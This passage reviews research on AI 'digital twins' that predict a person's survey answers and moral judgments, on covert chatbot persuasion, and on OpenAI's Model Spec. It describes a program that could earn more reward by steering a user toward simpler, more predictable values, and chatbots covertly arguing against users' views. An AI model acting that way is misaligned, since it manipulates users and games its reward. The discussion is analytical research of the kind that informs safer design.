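The best-known example is the study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhoods to their views on current issues. A language model then read each transcript and answered survey questions in that person's place. Participants also answered the questions themselves, twice, two weeks apart. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour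 of European Populations* (2026) cites the result that made the study famous: on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as participants reproduced them two weeks later.

A later revision of the paper, which used the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, gives these figures for the same survey. The last column is the first column divided by 79.5.

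| Source of the prediction | Accuracy (%) | Normalised accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35 | 44 |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3 | 75 |
| Person's demographics | 60.4 | 76 |
| Person's other survey answers | 69.3 | 87 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 | 92 |
| Person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 |

Giving everyone the most common answer already achieves a normalised accuracy of 75%, so the interview's 87% is less impressive than it sounds. Before normalising, the most common answer scored 59.3%, the interview scored 69.4%, and participants' own consistency was 79.5%. The interview therefore closed half the gap between the baseline and participants' consistency, and the interview and survey together closed two thirds of it.

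The highest achievable accuracy is below 100%. If all the questions had two possible answers and people varied at random, as in the 86% example, the best fixed predictions would be right between 79.5% and about 88% of the time. The lower figure applies if people always give the same answer to most questions and choose between the two answers with equal probability on the rest. The higher figure applies if their answers vary slightly on every question.

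The interview and the fixed survey questions did equally well overall, though interviews were better on work, religion and well-being, and surveys were better on attitudes. Most of the two-hour interview added little, because accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript.

Park and colleagues also checked whether each simulation resembled the person it was modeled on or just people in general. For 200 participants, they compared the simulations with a generic one that had no information about anyone. Simulations built from demographics agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the real person only 61%. Simulations built from the interview and survey agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the real person 73%. Designers of moral profiles could easily adopt this check.

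The simulations predicted conduct much less well than answers. Participants played five economic games for real money, making decisions such as how much to share or whether to trust another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. The simulations were off by 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Participants' own repeat choices differed by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how those values translate into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. The games are a narrow sample of conduct, and the interview wasn't designed around them, but the results clearly show that a profile can predict a person's answers well and still predict their actions badly.

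### Later tests of digital twins

In this research, a *digital twin* is a model built to answer as one particular person would. Some later results resemble Park and colleagues'. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes Twin-2K-500, a dataset of responses from 2,058 Americans who completed four rounds of surveys and tests. Twins built from it were about 72% accurate, or 88% after normalising.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports less favourable results. Twins with detailed data about each person scored 0.748 for accuracy, and twins with only demographics scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random answers still scored 0.629 because the measure gives partial credit for near misses.

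This seems to conflict with the 12-point gain that Park and colleagues got from adding interviews and surveys. One likely reason is that the twins in the 2025 test had to answer questions unlike those in their data, whereas Park and colleagues predicted some survey answers partly from others. The models also differed. If the type of question is the main reason, a twin that predicts Ines's opinions on religion and politics may not be much help in predicting what she would do about her father's phone.

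*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personality scores from their writing. In many cases the models' estimates stayed close to typical scores. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but it succeeded only on some traits. The paper concludes that a low average error is not evidence that a model fits the individual. If most people score about 4 out of 5 on kindness, a program that answers 4 for everybody will have a small average error but will be badly wrong about a ruthless person. VISTA had the same weakness with minority opinions, and people with unusual views have the most to gain from a profile of their own.

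### How far the asker can move the answer

An accurate prediction doesn't show that the interviewer found Ines's values, since the interviewer may have supplied them. The best recent measurements of this kind of influence concern politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 American voters used a general-purpose chatbot for four weeks, and the researchers then randomly divided them into three groups. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income for eight weeks, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

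Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

Part of the explanation is that the covert chatbot had few openings. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so. But people whose earlier conversations offered more openings saw over twice as many arguments, and their views shifted no more than other people's. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention in a conversation about something else is a weak form of persuasion.

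A values interview is closer to the open conversation in that the user has agreed to concentrate on the topic, but a good interviewer doesn't argue. The closest comparison is a smaller test in the same study, in which researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It gave either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. If half the people approved of social media after the balanced version, about 57% would approve after the favourable one. So a slant can shift opinion in an assigned conversation even if nobody announces it.

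These figures don't transfer directly to moral elicitation. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have settled views on it, and someone's convictions about abortion or her duty to her father may be much firmer. They also instructed the chatbot to persuade, while the program that wrote "loyalty" and "blessing" on a participant's card was not told to. An accidental slant may be weaker, but it is harder to look for because it could differ from one user to the next. The researchers measured the 21-point effect right after the conversation, so it may fade.

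Users can't be relied on to report covert persuasion either. People with the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them, but they trusted it about as much as the others trusted theirs.

An interview could also leave someone less sure of her views without reversing them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, with no sign that they increased it. If a series of counterexamples makes Ines waver, she may give her usual answer 75% of the time instead of 86%. The interview would then have lowered the maximum accuracy with which any profile can predict her answers.

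### Measuring the interview's own effect

A control group can separate the interview's influence from ordinary instability. Suppose 200 users judge the same 50 cases twice. In between, a program interviews half of them about their values and the other half about their holidays. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Agreement between | Values interview | Holiday interview |
|---|---|---|
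| User's first and second answers | 66% | 76% |
| Profile and user's first answers | 62% | No profile |
| Profile and user's second answers | 74% | No profile |

The holiday group shows how much people's answers vary without the values interview. The interview caused the additional 10 points of disagreement, and the profile fits users' answers after the interview better than their answers before it. Researchers who collected only the second set of answers, as Blair and colleagues did in their study of respect, would report 74% and could not tell how much of it came from the interview.

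The change may still be an improvement, because the interview might have reminded users of something they had overlooked. Designers could investigate by randomly assigning users to two interviewers, one that brings up family duty and one that brings up independence. If the two groups' answers diverge, the interviewers' suggestions have affected the profiles. If both groups' answers shift in the same direction, reflection is a more likely explanation, though the interviewers could also share a bias.

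### Which self to serve

Keswani and colleagues ask whether a program should follow a person's earlier preference, her later one, both, or neither once her values have changed. Some programmers give recent choices more weight, and others treat variation as noise and try to average it out. The right method depends on why her answers changed, and as in the kidney studies, her choices alone don't show why. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar complaint about preference rankings.

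The problem is worse if the program can cause the change. Keswani and colleagues cite *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll and colleagues, 2024) on this subject. A *reward function* is the numerical score that a system is trained to increase. Suppose a program earns a point for each correct prediction, and Ines gives her usual answer in hard cases 70% of the time. It can earn at most 70 points per hundred cases. If its conversations lead her to adopt a simple rule that she follows 95% of the time, it can earn 95 without learning anything about what she valued before. Training could favour whatever style of conversation has this effect, even if nobody intends it.

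There are three obvious answers, and all of them have costs:

- **Serve the earlier self.** The program gains nothing by changing her, but it will also ignore a real change of mind.
- **Serve the later self.** The program can follow her as she learns, but it is rewarded for influence. Her approval of the new values doesn't settle the matter, because the same influence may have produced it.
- **Serve the self she would be after reflection.** This avoids both problems in principle, but someone has to decide what counts as good reflection, and the program has to guess the result.

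A more practical approach is to ask Ines beforehand which kinds of change she would accept. She might accept a change prompted by new facts or a talk with her sister, but reject one caused by an assistant repeating itself. This would rule out the crudest manipulation. But someone with a narrow upbringing might reject in advance the conversations that would have improved her views, so a person's earlier objections shouldn't always be decisive.

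### OpenAI's position

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that models must understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as describing "faithfulness to human intent" as the foundation, meaning that a model should help people pursue what matters to them. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within both.

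*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on the reflective self, in which OpenAI wants a model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more thought. For example, she might regret sending an angry email, and the model can raise this with her. But if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", it replaces her judgment with its own, so it must not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has already made.

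The rules on memory apply the same idea to profiles. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), models should distinguish what a user said from what they inferred, and should not turn a single request into a lasting preference. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. Models should also respect the setting in which they learned something. If a user has mentioned her pregnancy, a draft email to her colleagues should not reveal it. This rule is close to Nissenbaum's account of privacy as the appropriate flow of information.

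Suppose Ines has told her assistant never to open her father's messages, and a stranger writes to him asking for bank details. Her profile predicts that she would want the message opened. Under these rules, the assistant should leave it closed, tell her what it has noticed and ask whether to open it. This seems the right way to use an uncertain profile, because if the prediction is wrong, she only has to answer an unnecessary question and her father keeps his privacy. It works less well when the assistant can't reach her and the money is about to leave his account.

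Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases. The Spec also describes intended behaviour, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

Helping someone reflect can also influence her. OpenAI wants its models to approach questions objectively unless a user asks them to take a side, but the assistant still has to choose what to mention. Ines may tell it to open the message if it starts with the money her father lost last time, but she may not if it starts with her promise to leave his friends' messages alone.
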